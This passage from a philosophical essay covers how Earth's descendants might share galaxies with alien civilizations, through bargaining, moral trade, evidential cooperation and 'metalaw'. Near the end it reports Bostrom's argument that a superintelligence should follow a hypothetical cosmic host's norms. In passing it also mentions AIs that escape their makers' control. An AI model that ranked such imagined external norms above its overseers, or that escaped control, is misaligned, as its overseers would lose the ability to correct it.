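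If two sources had equal weight and both valued galaxies as A does, all splits would have the same total utility, so even a slight preference for diversity could decide in favor of sharing. That preference would also explain why someone might prefer an even split to a coin toss. Nash bargaining treats the two as equally good in this case, but the coin toss would fill all the galaxies with cities or all of them with libraries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly doubt that people who like to divide their charitable donations would be just as happy to toss a coin and give everything to one cause.

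Diversity is a weaker reason to give any particular civilization a share. Earth's descendants could create variety on their own, for example by building cities in some galaxies and libraries in others. A civilization that tortured its young would also add variety, but hardly anyone would want to give it a galaxy for that reason.

### Moral trade

Bargaining would be less necessary if civilizations came to agree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that we shouldn't count on this, partly for the same reasons that Carlsmith doubts humans would agree. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are good, because both help with almost any goal, but this agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their goals more exactly.

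Forethought especially doubts that humans would agree with each other after reflection while aliens disagreed with them. If the best futures are very specific, human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same one. Something else would have to, such as unusually strong arguments for the correct moral view, and those might persuade aliens too. This is a good reason to doubt that the main moral division will be between humans and everyone else, but it depends on the assumption that only very specific futures achieve most of the possible value. If many different futures were nearly as good as the best one, human nature might be enough to lead people to one of them.

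People who continue to disagree can help each other through *moral trade*, which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote about in 2015. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Each gives up something minor and thinks the world has improved.

Civilizations could make the same kind of trade. Suppose H and A start with 50 galaxies each, and ten of the hundred are close to H's home. H would gladly give up two distant galaxies to get one nearby, while A doesn't care where its galaxies are. If A owns five of the nearby galaxies, it can exchange them for ten distant ones. H ends up with 45 galaxies that it likes better than its original 50, and A has 55. Groups might also trade because one is more patient than the other or more willing to take risks.

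Sometimes the same galaxy can serve two sets of values. Forethought imagines people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom agreeing to create beings who are both blissful and wise. The library builders might likewise let Earth's descendants live in their libraries. If each side got 90% of what it wanted from every galaxy, both would much prefer this to getting half the galaxies each.

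### When trade fails

Forethought expects trade to achieve much less between groups that both want as many galaxies as possible and don't care where the galaxies are or when they get them. Such groups could still gain by using galaxies in a way they both value, but a galaxy used in the way one group likes best is likely to be nearly worthless to the other.

Groups with similar values can be especially poor trading partners. Two peoples who both care most about worship but follow different gods have little to offer each other, because they can't worship both gods at once. Either could trade more easily with people who care mainly about the environment. Likewise, two human movements that wanted to fill the universe with slightly different kinds of happiness might trade more easily with a group that wanted to build libraries than with each other.

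A good moral view also needs supporters who control something worth trading. If a few people hold all the power, they may not include anyone with that view. Majority rule can also block trades, because most voters might ban something they care little about but a minority cares about enormously.

The timing of these deals also matters. In a note to the essay, Forethought says it mostly has in mind deals made before anyone settles distant galaxies, so people would be trading claims to places they hadn't reached. People might be easier to satisfy now, while modest wealth would meet many of their needs. Once extremely rich, they might care mainly about things they could never have enough of. They also don't yet know what they will want after reflection, which could make them more willing to accept a fair procedure.

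Groups on Earth could make early deals of this kind with each other, but not with civilizations that nobody has found. Whether civilizations could cooperate without ever making contact is a separate question.

These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic, though not very. He once thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future would be less than 1% of what it could be. He now estimates 5% to 10%.

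### Threats

A group can also bargain by threatening to do something terrible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

Nash bargaining can reward threats. If A could convince H that failed talks would lead to something as bad for H as owning every galaxy would be good, H's share would fall from 33 galaxies to 11, even if A never carried out the threat. Scrupulous groups may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own this way.

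Some groups might carry out their threats. In Forethought's example, 1% of all resources goes to creating the worst possible things and 99% to creating the best. If good and bad count equally, the future achieves 98% of its possible value. If the bad things count a hundred times as much, the future's total value is negative.

People who give suffering extra weight therefore have much more to fear from bargaining than people who don't. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. But it is unsure whether every group would accept a law against them, or whether anyone could write a clear one. Existing laws forbid many forms of blackmail but usually let people refuse to do a good deed unless they are paid. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about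 threats might prompt people to make them.

### Writing the brief for an absent civilization

All five rules assume that we know what each source wants, or at least how much weight it has. If the library builders are only hypothetical, someone on Earth has to write the instructions for their delegate.

An absent civilization can't correct a mistake in the instructions that represent it. Suppose whoever writes the instructions wrongly assumes that the builders, like H, value each extra galaxy less than the last. The two sources would then seem to have the same kind of utility function, and Nash bargaining would give them 50 galaxies each. The builders' true utility would be 0.5, compared with 0.67 under accurate instructions. If the writer instead assumed that the builders needed only one galaxy of libraries, they might get just that, for a true utility of 0.01.

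An honest author who admits being unsure what the builders want could still deprive them of most of the galaxies. Suppose the author thinks there is a 50% chance that the builders want every galaxy as much as A does, and a 50% chance that one galaxy would satisfy them completely. Adding expected utilities would give them only one galaxy, because each additional one has a 50% chance of being worth nothing to them, whereas Nash bargaining from a fallback of zero would give them 33.

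An author who wanted the galaxies for humans could make the builders easy to satisfy, and nobody would be there to object. On Earth, beings that can't speak for themselves are already treated badly without being able to object. Forethought observes that oppressed groups have won much of humanity's moral progress by protesting and persuading, but chickens can do neither, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them every day. People might also design digital minds that never complain.

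A different person could write instructions on the aliens' behalf, and we could reward that person for getting galaxies for them. This might reduce the bias in humanity's favor, but the reward would give the advocate a reason to exaggerate what the aliens want, and the advocate would know no more about them than we do. Several advocates could present different guesses, but we would still have to decide how likely each guess was.

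The absent delegate can't take part in moral trade either. A real civilization can reject a bad offer, suggest a better one or give something in return. The author can only imagine what the builders would say, so each "deal" is just humans deciding how much to leave them.

Setting aside some galaxies would require fewer guesses. We would have to decide how many to leave, but we wouldn't have to guess whether the builders wanted libraries. If they arrived, they could use the galaxies as they chose or trade them for others. If nobody arrived, the galaxies would go unused for as long as we reserved them.

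## Cooperation with civilizations that can never be contacted

Moral trade requires civilizations to exchange offers. In a very large universe, most civilizations would be too far apart for even one signal to pass between them. Oesterheld argues that they could still cooperate, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar civilizations will choose. Researchers now call this *evidential cooperation*.

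### A game against near copies

The argument starts with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, Hofstadter writes to 20 people who can't talk to each other and care only about their own money. Each replies with either C, which gives $2 to every other player, or D, which gives $5 to the player who chose it. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players. Each player earns $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do, but everyone gets only $5 if they all choose D, compared with $38 if they all choose C.

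Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you in identical rooms. If brains work deterministically, the copies will do whatever you do, so you will end up with either $38 or $5. The players could also be near copies. One might have forgotten a childhood memory, and another might have received the letter in a different typeface. You could no longer be certain that they would match your choice, but they very likely would.

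A causal decision theorist chooses D because their own reply has no effect on what the others write. An evidential decision theorist chooses C because choosing it is strong evidence that the others will too.

You can't exploit this by adopting the rule "everyone cooperates except me". If a player called Dennis reasons that everyone but Dennis should cooperate, a similar player called Dana will probably reason that everyone but Dana should.

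### From copies to distant civilizations

Oesterheld doubts that this reasoning matters much between people on Earth, who can usually make agreements and punish cheats. But a large enough universe would contain enormous numbers of civilizations, some of which would think about these dilemmas much as we do. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that space is infinite in the simplest and most popular cosmological model.

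Earth's descendants might fill most of their region with happy cities, while library builders forever out of reach fill theirs with libraries. One more city would add little for Earth's descendants, but a great library in its place might be worth a lot by the builders' standards. The builders could similarly let people live in some of their libraries. Neither side would ever find out what the other did, but each would have a reason to help, because its own decision to help makes it more likely that the other side, reasoning the same way, helps too.

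Cooperation without contact works only if both sides care about what happens throughout the universe, including places they can never reach. A civilization that cares only about the libraries it can visit gains nothing if we build libraries here. But a civilization doesn't need to get help from the same one it helps. Earth's descendants might help a civilization that could never do anything for them, because their choice is evidence that others in a similar position will help them.

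### A worked example

Suppose two civilizations with different values each control one region. If a civilization uses its region for its own values, it produces 1 unit of value by its own standards and nothing by the other's. If it compromises, it produces 0.8 by its own standards and 0.6 by the other's. This is how much value you would get from both regions together:

| | The other pursues its own values | The other compromises |
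|---|---|---|
| You pursue your own values | 1 | 1.6 |
| You compromise | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Whatever the other civilization does, compromising costs you 0.2. But if both compromise, each gets 1.4 instead of 1.

Let *p* be the probability that the other civilization compromises if you do, and *q* the probability that it compromises if you don't. Compromising has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.6*p*, and pursuing your own values has an expected value of 1 + 0.6*q*. Compromising is better when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. If your compromise raises the probability from 30% to 80%, the expected value of compromising is 1.28, compared with 1.18 for pursuing your own values. If it raises the probability only from 50% to 70%, pursuing your own values is better, with an expected value of 1.30 compared with 1.22.

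One third is a lot to expect of a link between alien minds, but the condition changes when there are many civilizations. Suppose that a billion others share your values and a billion share the library builders' values. Your choice is now evidence about what both groups choose. You lose 0.2 for each additional civilization with your values that compromises, and you gain 0.6 for each additional one with the builders' values that does.

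If your compromise makes each civilization with your values one percentage point more likely to compromise, you should expect ten million more of them to do so, for a loss of two million units. If it makes each civilization with the builders' values only half a point more likely to compromise, you should expect five million more of them to do so, for a gain of three million. The net gain is one million units, so you should compromise even though your choice is only weak evidence about what any other civilization will do. The 0.2 units you lose in your own region are negligible by comparison. With groups of equal size, compromise results in a net gain if your choice is more than a third as much evidence about civilizations with the builders' values as about those with yours.

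### What the argument recommends

Oesterheld also considers an idealized case with many civilizations that have unrelated goals and always make the same choice. Each can either produce *b* units for itself or produce *c* units for each of *k* civilizations chosen at random. If they all help others, each should expect to receive *k* × *c*, so helping is better whenever *k* × *c* is greater than *b*. In this case, a civilization should give its own values no priority.

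Finnveden draws more cautious conclusions, which he calls speculative, in *Implications of ECL* (2023). He thinks we should give some weight to the universe-wide values of evolved aliens. But he would be surprised if a random alien's values deserved more than half as much weight as our own, because our choices are probably better evidence about what civilizations that share our values will do. He is less sure about machines that have escaped their makers' control, since their minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours.

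Cooperating with civilizations we can never contact also gives us a reason to help library builders we can reach. If distant civilizations care about libraries everywhere, we serve their values by leaving a galaxy to the nearby builders. Someone who doesn't value libraries for their own sake might therefore still value a galaxy of them, perhaps up to half as much as a galaxy of cities.

We should also care somewhat less about *which* universe-wide values control a particular region. Suppose two movements on Earth, one for cities and one for libraries, are competing for influence over the future. The supporters of cities could spend their money on this contest or on preventing a disaster that both movements fear. If they prevent the disaster, they lose some influence here. But the supporters of libraries on some distant planet probably face the same choice and are then more likely to choose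 the same way, which would give cities more influence there.

Finnveden applies this argument to people who mainly want to create good lives and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about the choices of people who don't share his values as about the choices of people who do. If so, he should care at least 10% as much about the values of people who don't share his as about his own. But he doesn't think the argument changes much about today's most important rivalries, such as the one between the United States and China, because these are not mainly conflicts between universe-wide values.

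### Dividing the gains without talking

Civilizations that want to compromise still have to choose the same compromise. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who own cakes. The first has one strawberry and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. They would all be better off if the first had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second had the other strawberry cake, and the third had the other two vanilla cakes. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off than they started, and the players must send their cakes without discussing which division to choose.

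*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem and shows that the civilizations can get all the possible gains from cooperation only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose Earth's descendants could produce three units of library value for each unit of city value they gave up, while the builders could produce one unit of city value for each unit of library value they gave up. If Earth's descendants gave up one unit of city value and the builders gave up two units of library value, there would be one more unit of each in total. If they all maximized the same sum, they would already have made this exchange.

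Treutlein thinks civilizations shouldn't choose the weights just by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, because this could leave some of them worse off than if nobody had compromised. He suggests they might instead settle on the Nash bargaining solution, since its axioms are plausible enough that similar reasoners might pick it independently. If enough civilizations did, the compromise would work much like a norm, which is one way Bostrom's cosmic host could come to share rules.

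Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a *dependency equilibrium* to show that such a compromise can be stable. This is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium, but so can any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as each pursuing their own values. The idea therefore does not determine which compromise civilizations should choose.

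The gains can also be small. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two kinds of civilization with equal resources, and each civilization can spend its resources on either kind's values. The gains depend on how likely each civilization thinks it is that another has the other kind's values. We can also lower this figure to allow for weaker evidence about how the other kind will choose. His formulas give these gains over everyone pursuing their own values:

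| Weight on civilizations with the other values | Utility is the square root of resources | Utility is the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources. When utility is the square root of resources, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the weight on the other kind, because a lower weight means that they can help us less and that it makes sense for us to do less for them. If half of all civilizations have the other values, but our choice gives only a third as much evidence about what they will choose as about what our own kind will, the weight falls to 25% and most of the gain disappears.

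Both columns are based on the assumption that each extra unit of resources in a region is worth less than the last. This is a problem for the argument, because some of the people most likely to have universe-wide values are total utilitarians, for whom extra resources don't lose value in this way.

Treutlein also finds that the Nash solution can be unstable when some civilizations could do better by cooperating only with each other. Each civilization would then have to guess which group to join.

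### Why causal decision theorists refuse

A causal decision theorist rejects the argument at its first step, because our choice has no effect on distant civilizations. On this view, if we compromise, we just lose 0.2.

Many philosophers side with causal decision theory on *Newcomb's problem*. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You can take just the closed box, or you can also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, and causal decision theorists take both. Oesterheld cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes and about 20% favored taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both.

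Causal theorists also argue that evidential reasoning leads to bad medical decisions. In one example, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses. Of those with the gene, 89% die if they chew gum and 99% die if they don't. For those without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but most people who chew it are carriers, so chewing is evidence of having the gene. An evidential decision theorist therefore seems to have to give up gum.

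Oesterheld replies that the gene influences both the choice and the disease, whereas similar reasoners make the same choice because they follow the same reasoning. Several decision theories distinguish these cases and recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with a copy. An evidential decision theorist might also be able to chew gum. If the gene works by giving people a craving, a choice made after studying the statistics reveals little about whether you have it.

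No experiment could settle the dispute, because if you cooperate with your copy and win, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you would have won more by defecting.

Causal theorists accept cooperation with copies in one situation, when you can commit to it before you are copied, because your commitment will cause the copies to cooperate. This doesn't help with distant civilizations, whose decisions don't derive from ours. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, so a commitment made now could bind huge numbers of your future selves. But they would mostly share your values, so this would do little for the library builders.

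Treutlein notes that people who give evidential decision theory even a small probability of being true may have reason to act on it, because much more is at stake if it is. Riché uses the same argument to defend a high recovered share, and it is no stronger here.

### Would alien minds choose as we do?

Even similar people often choose differently. When Hofstadter ran his game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated. One of the six decided by tossing a coin. Another player noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that the others thought as he did, so he expected about a third of them to cooperate and concluded that he should therefore defect.

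*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes artificial agents that cooperate because they correctly expect their copies to make the same decision. But we can't assume that even identical machines will decide alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told language models how similar the other player was. When the stated similarity was 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued that cooperating had the higher expected payoff, and sometimes that two rational players would both defect. If the same program can use either argument, we can't expect an alien to follow our reasoning just because it is intelligent.

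Oesterheld agrees that the correlations are probably weak, and he is willing to assume that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all. But if a billion others do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should still expect ten million more to cooperate. This is a good reply to the worry that every link is weak, but it isn't enough, because the ten million might mostly share our values, and we don't need to compromise with agents who do.

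The recommendation to cooperate depends on whether our choice is nearly as good evidence about the choices of civilizations with other values as about those of civilizations that share ours. Oesterheld thinks it might be, because creatures with almost any goals could use the same decision theory. Finnveden points out that the argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are, but adds that the people whose decisions are most like ours may also tend to share our values. Nobody has measured how the strength of the evidence compares in the two cases.

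Some civilizations might also be more likely to defect if we cooperate. Oesterheld shows that in a large group, these negative correlations can't outweigh the positive ones by much on average. For example, if A always does the opposite of both B and C, then B and C always do the same thing. With cooperation scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* civilizations can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero when *n* is a billion. This limits the problem for the average civilization, but ours might be an exception.

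Working out what our choice implies about an alien that isn't a copy of us poses a deeper difficulty. The alien is trying to work out the same thing about civilizations like ours, so each answer depends on the other. Treutlein concludes that we can't neatly separate forming these beliefs from making the decision. Max Daniel, who read a draft, said this was one of his reasons for doubting that evidential cooperation has practical implications for humans.

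### Knowing too much

If we have enough evidence about how others choose, our own choice can add nothing to what we know about theirs. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers Alice and Sue, who belong to a population in which an unknown fraction of people cooperate. If Alice knew the fraction exactly, and knew that people chose independently, her own choice would be no evidence about Sue's. If she doesn't know the fraction, her decision to cooperate is some evidence that it is high.

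Suppose Alice's uncertainty about the fraction follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to *a*, which is centered on one half and becomes narrower as *a* increases. If she cooperates, her probability that Sue cooperates should be (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1). If she defects, it should be *a*/(2*a* + 1), which is lower by 1/(2*a* + 1). When *a* is 1, every fraction is equally likely and the difference is exactly one third, so two civilizations in the worked example would break even by compromising. When *a* is 10, the difference is less than 5 percentage points.

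The paper uses this to defend causal decision theory. It argues that people who are very uncertain about what causes their own decisions may be drawn to evidential reasoning, but would see that they should reason causally if they had more detailed knowledge. An evidential decision theorist can reply that we have to decide with what we know now, and we know almost nothing about how often distant civilizations cooperate. If the same unknown rate applies to civilizations whatever their values, even a tiny difference in that rate is enough to matter when there are billions of them.

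People seem to cooperate less once they know what the other player has chosen. In experiments Oesterheld describes, 97% of participants defected after hearing that the other player had defected, 84% after hearing that the other player had cooperated, and 63% when they heard nothing. Those who heard nothing may have been treating their own choice as evidence of the other player's, although the usual explanation is that they were being irrational.

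Learning about our own position could also remove our reason to cooperate. If Earth's descendants discovered that their region is unusually rich and that hardly any other civilization can produce what they value, they would expect to lose from a compromise they might have gladly accepted earlier.

Oesterheld's reply relies on *updatelessness*, following the policy you would have committed to before you learned where you stood. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Once you have seen tails, paying only costs you $100. An updateless person pays anyway, and an updateless civilization would keep to the compromise even after finding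 out that it was rich.

This reply is convincing for a civilization that made the commitment while still ignorant, but much less so for one that first hears of the idea after learning that it would lose. Oesterheld mentions arguments that such a civilization should cooperate too, but admits that they are more complicated and not well established. A civilization that wanted to cooperate might therefore do best to commit before it learns much about its neighbors. But it would then have to choose a compromise while knowing very little about what anyone else wanted.

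### Infinitely many civilizations

The simplest way for the universe to be large enough is for it to be infinite, but then comparing totals no longer shows which outcome is better. If infinitely many civilizations get 1 unit each, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if they each get 1.4 units.

We could try comparing the changes instead of the totals. If everyone in the worked example compromises, you lose 0.2 in each region whose owners share your values and gain 0.6 in each region whose owners have the builders' values. If there are infinitely many of both, whether you gain or lose overall depends on how we group the regions, even if every region is eventually included. If each group has one region of each kind, you gain 0.4 per group. If each group has ten regions with your values and one with the builders' values, you lose 1.4 per group.

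A natural solution is to imagine a sphere growing outwards from Earth and check whether the average change per region inside it approaches a fixed value. If the two kinds of civilization are equally common everywhere, the average approaches a gain of 0.2 per region. But anyone who uses this method has to explain why the regions' locations should matter when the argument assumes that distance makes no moral difference.

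Oesterheld expects that a good theory of infinite value would keep most of the conclusions we reach in finite cases, though he doesn't prove it. This is reasonable, since infinities complicate nearly every attempt to add up value in an infinite universe, including ordinary decisions about whom to help on Earth. Treutlein is more worried by the possibility of a continuous range of civilizations and value systems. His model assumes a finite number of civilizations, and he thinks the general case might raise entirely new problems.

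## Norms set by a wider community of civilizations

Civilizations that cooperate, through treaties or because they reason alike, may come to share rules. Humans would then have to decide whether to follow rules they had no part in making. Lawyers instead tried to write such rules themselves.

### Metalaw

In 1956 the Washington lawyer Andrew Haley told a space congress in Rome that the Golden Rule might not work with aliens. *Time* quoted him as saying, "We must treat them as they desire to be treated." He gave the name *metalaw* to the law that would govern dealings between intelligent species.

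Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, explains Haley's rule that we should do unto others as they would have us do unto them. Treating aliens as we would like to be treated might injure or even destroy them. For example, we might welcome visitors into a warm room full of oxygen without knowing that oxygen poisons them.

Freitas points out that we can't follow this rule until we know what the aliens want, and that the contact needed to learn this might damage their society. The rule also fails when both sides want the same thing. If Earth's descendants and the library builders both want a galaxy, each has to offer it to the other, much as in Baum's race to give way.

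Bohlander, in *Metalaw*, argues that the rule that each side must do what the other wants cancels itself out, because neither side may insist on what it wants. He adapts an example in which humans and aliens win a war as allies. The aliens customarily enslave and eat the defeated, and would be deeply offended if the humans didn't join in. The rule requires the humans to take part, but also requires the aliens to excuse them.

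This seems too strong as a general objection. Two friends can each cook what the other likes without contradiction. The rule fails only when one side wants the other to act against its own wishes, but that is when people most need a law. As Bohlander says, the two sides would have to compromise, and the rule provides neither a method for doing so nor a judge.

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan proposed eleven more specific rules, with the strongest first:

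1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule if obeying would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent species have equal rights in principle.
4. Each species may determine its own affairs.
5. No species may harm another.
6. Each species has a right to its own living space.
7. Each species may defend itself against harm.
8. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
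9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. Each species must keep its agreements.
11. Helping another species is an ethical principle, not a legal duty.

Fasan based these on a few assumptions about living things, such as that they try to survive, and on Kant's *categorical imperative*, under which any rational being should act only on principles that could hold for everyone. A principle that allows murder defeats itself, because if everybody murdered, the would-be murderer would die too.

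The ranking sometimes settles who should have a galaxy. If the library builders need it to survive and Earth's descendants only want to grow, the eighth rule favors the builders. But if both civilizations are safe at home, the rules offer little guidance. They entitle each species to living space but don't specify how much, and an empty galaxy isn't yet anyone's living space. Bohlander also worries that a species could combine its right to self-defense with the priority on its own preservation to justify exterminating another.

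### Legislating for strangers

Bohlander mainly objects that only humans have contributed to metalaw, and that they know of only one civilization. *Xenology* argues that Kant's imperative can't govern relations between beings with very different kinds of awareness, any more than it can guide our dealings with beehives. It also finds that every proposed metalaw rests on human psychology. *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration* (Korbitz, 2010) adds that scientific thinking about aliens has changed since Haley's time in ways that may undermine some of his assumptions.

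These objections show that humans can't bind aliens by writing rules on their own, but humans could still propose them. If the library builders accepted Fasan's list, their agreement would give it authority, even though a human wrote it.

Bohlander also thinks that metalaw could help humans work out their own position before they meet aliens. Suppose a ship arrives carrying every member of a nomadic species, and humans can avoid slavery or extinction only by destroying the ship. Human law does not settle whether the ban on genocide should still protect the species, because it was written with only wars between humans in mind.

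### Who the cosmic host might be

Bostrom considers the possibility that others have already made the rules. He uses the term "cosmic host" for those whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, who might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent machines, a god, or beings running a simulation we live in.

Bostrom thinks there probably is a cosmic host, because there are many ways for one to exist. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. If our world is a simulation, at least one simulator exists. Humans might also create a superintelligence that becomes part of a host later. Bostrom can therefore be fairly confident that there is a host without being confident in any one of these possibilities. For example, if four independent possibilities each had a 30%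 chance of being true, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was true. Bostrom doesn't give figures, and his possibilities aren't independent.

However, we would have very different reasons to obey these hosts. A simulator might be able to switch off the Earth, while a civilization in another universe couldn't physically affect it. So even if we are confident that some host exists, we may not know whether it can do anything to us. And if the civilizations in a large universe ignored one another, they would have no common policy for us to follow.

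### How the host could care and have influence

Bostrom next argues that the host may not control every region and may still care about what happens in the ones it doesn't. Some may be too far away to reach, and it might also choose not to interfere. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child will choose the farm.

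The host might care about our welfare, or it might have strategic reasons to care about how we act. For example, suppose one member, A, wants another member, B, to protect a region. If B's decision depends on how it expects humans to behave, A has a reason to want us to behave in whatever way would persuade B.

A host that can't reach us could still influence us through places it controls. For example, it might build human-friendly cities in its own galaxies only if it predicted that civilizations like ours would spare its libraries. We would have a reason to spare the libraries if we cared about those cities and expected the host to predict us accurately. A civilization that cared only about its own region would have no such reason, unless it expected to meet the host later.

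### From preferences to norms

Even if the host's members have preferences about us, they may not have norms. A *norm* is a standard that several parties understand and expect one another to follow, and that they maintain by enforcing it or restraining themselves. If one civilization can impose a rule on everyone else with almost no effort, that is domination rather than a norm.

Norms could form through contact. Neighboring civilizations might agree not to cross a border, and each could watch for the other's ships. But they couldn't easily check what the other was doing deep inside its territory, and a complaint might take millions of years to arrive. Such agreements would therefore probably deal mainly with what each side can see at the border.

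Norms among civilizations could also form through influence. Great powers on Earth often shape what smaller countries do without governing them, because influence takes fewer resources than conquest. A civilization might do the same in regions it doesn't rule. This could easily turn into domination, since the weaker side may go along only because it has no choice.

Civilizations that never make contact might still settle on the same policies because their reasoning is correlated, as in evidential cooperation. Such norms could apply across any distance, but only among civilizations that reason similarly enough.

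Bostrom suggests that advanced societies might also come to want the same things once they have AI advisers and can redesign their own minds. Humans haven't converged, but he doesn't think this is strong evidence about what will happen after such large changes. He even considers the possibility that nearly all AIs that escape their makers' control end up with the same goal.

His argument therefore depends on five assumptions. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some useful sense, and at least some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale. They must also have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is about a 33% chance that all five are true. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about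 3%.

We can doubt each of these assumptions. An octopus is well adapted to its surroundings without making treaties. Some civilizations might have no interest in anything beyond their home. Some might sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient, and it isn't clear why norms that others agreed on in the meantime should bind them.

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, replies that even a small chance that cosmic cooperation works would justify some investment in it. He compares this to saving a bumblebee that has strayed into your house, which he describes as cooperating with "the great unknown". He doesn't think you must devote your life to saving bumblebees. This is a reasonable argument for small gestures, but a civilization would need a stronger argument to give up a galaxy.

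### Reasons to obey

Bostrom thinks we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. He illustrates the prudential reasons with a worker who deals only with a junior manager. The worker should still pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react. The comparison is weaker for humans today because nobody on Earth seems to take orders from a cosmic host.

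One of Bostrom's moral reasons is *constitutive*, meaning that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. He compares a society's moral norms to grammar. We learn the rules of a language from how people speak, correcting for their mistakes, and we can learn moral norms in the same way from how people praise and blame each other. If people condemn someone because they have a simple fact wrong, they aren't applying a real norm, since they would change their minds if they knew the truth.

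Nick Bostrom thinks norms form levels because communities do. A family has its own norms and belongs to a larger society, which belongs to humanity. The cosmic host's norms might be the highest level. Its members might have followed their reasoning much further than we have and brought their behavior much closer to their ideals. On this view, a human who breaks a cosmic norm might be doing something wrong even if everyone on Earth approves.

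Another of Bostrom's moral reasons is that if there are independent moral truths, the host's members are probably at least as good as we are at discovering them. He also gives *derivative* reasons, which come from ordinary duties to cooperate and to respect other people's wishes. He illustrates these with the passenger who leaves the train window open and the guest who follows the rules of the house. He adds an immigrant who may have a duty to obey a mildly harmful law, even though they had no part in making it and nobody would notice a violation.

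These examples depend on relationships we might not have with the host. The passengers breathe the same air, the house belongs to someone, and the immigrant usually benefits from living in the country. If train passengers on another continent wanted us to keep our window open, most of us would give their wishes little weight, however many of them there were. The library builders' wishes about a galaxy they will never see might seem similarly irrelevant.

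Bostrom could reply that outsiders' wishes can matter even when they are far away. We might think people on another continent could reasonably object if we tortured someone in our compartment. But their objection would matter mainly because torture harms its victim, and that harm would be reason enough to stop without a cosmic norm.

### Good cosmic citizens

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build, or become, should be a *good cosmic citizen* that respects the host's norms, cooperates broadly and contributes to the wider community. He compares this to raising children to be good citizens, who can still pursue their own interests within limits. The norms might similarly allow Earth's descendants to use some of their galaxies as they like.

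We might have some say in the norms. Bostrom suggests that we could offer arguments freely, since a good argument helps everyone. But if we merely liked one norm more than another, we might have to use up some influence to get our preferred norm adopted. We could earn influence through our own resources, receive an allowance meant for weak civilizations, or get help from a generous member of the community. He expects our fair share of influence to be quite small.

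He also thinks that the host may want us to build a superintelligence. Humans have little power beyond the surface of one planet and don't know what the host wants. A superintelligence could be much better at working out cosmic norms and acting on them. One that fully shared the host's aims would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist.

Bostrom therefore tentatively thinks the host would dislike delays that significantly raise the chance that humans never build a superintelligence. He doesn't think it would much mind the lost time itself, since a century is short by astronomical standards. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company that is a year ahead of its rivals stops to check its safety measures. This pause would probably end on schedule, because the rivals would soon catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade governments to ban all advanced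 AI worldwide just before anyone can build a superintelligence. This ban might never end, because it could gain supporters and powerful enforcement agencies.

But the host would also care what kind of superintelligence it got. Suppose a cooperative one is worth 1 to the host, a hostile one −1, and none at all 0. If a superintelligence built now had an 80% chance of being cooperative and was otherwise hostile, its expected value would be 0.6. If a delay raised that chance to 90%, the expected value would be 0.8 times the chance that humans still built one. The host would then favor the delay if it added less than a 25% chance that humans never built one.

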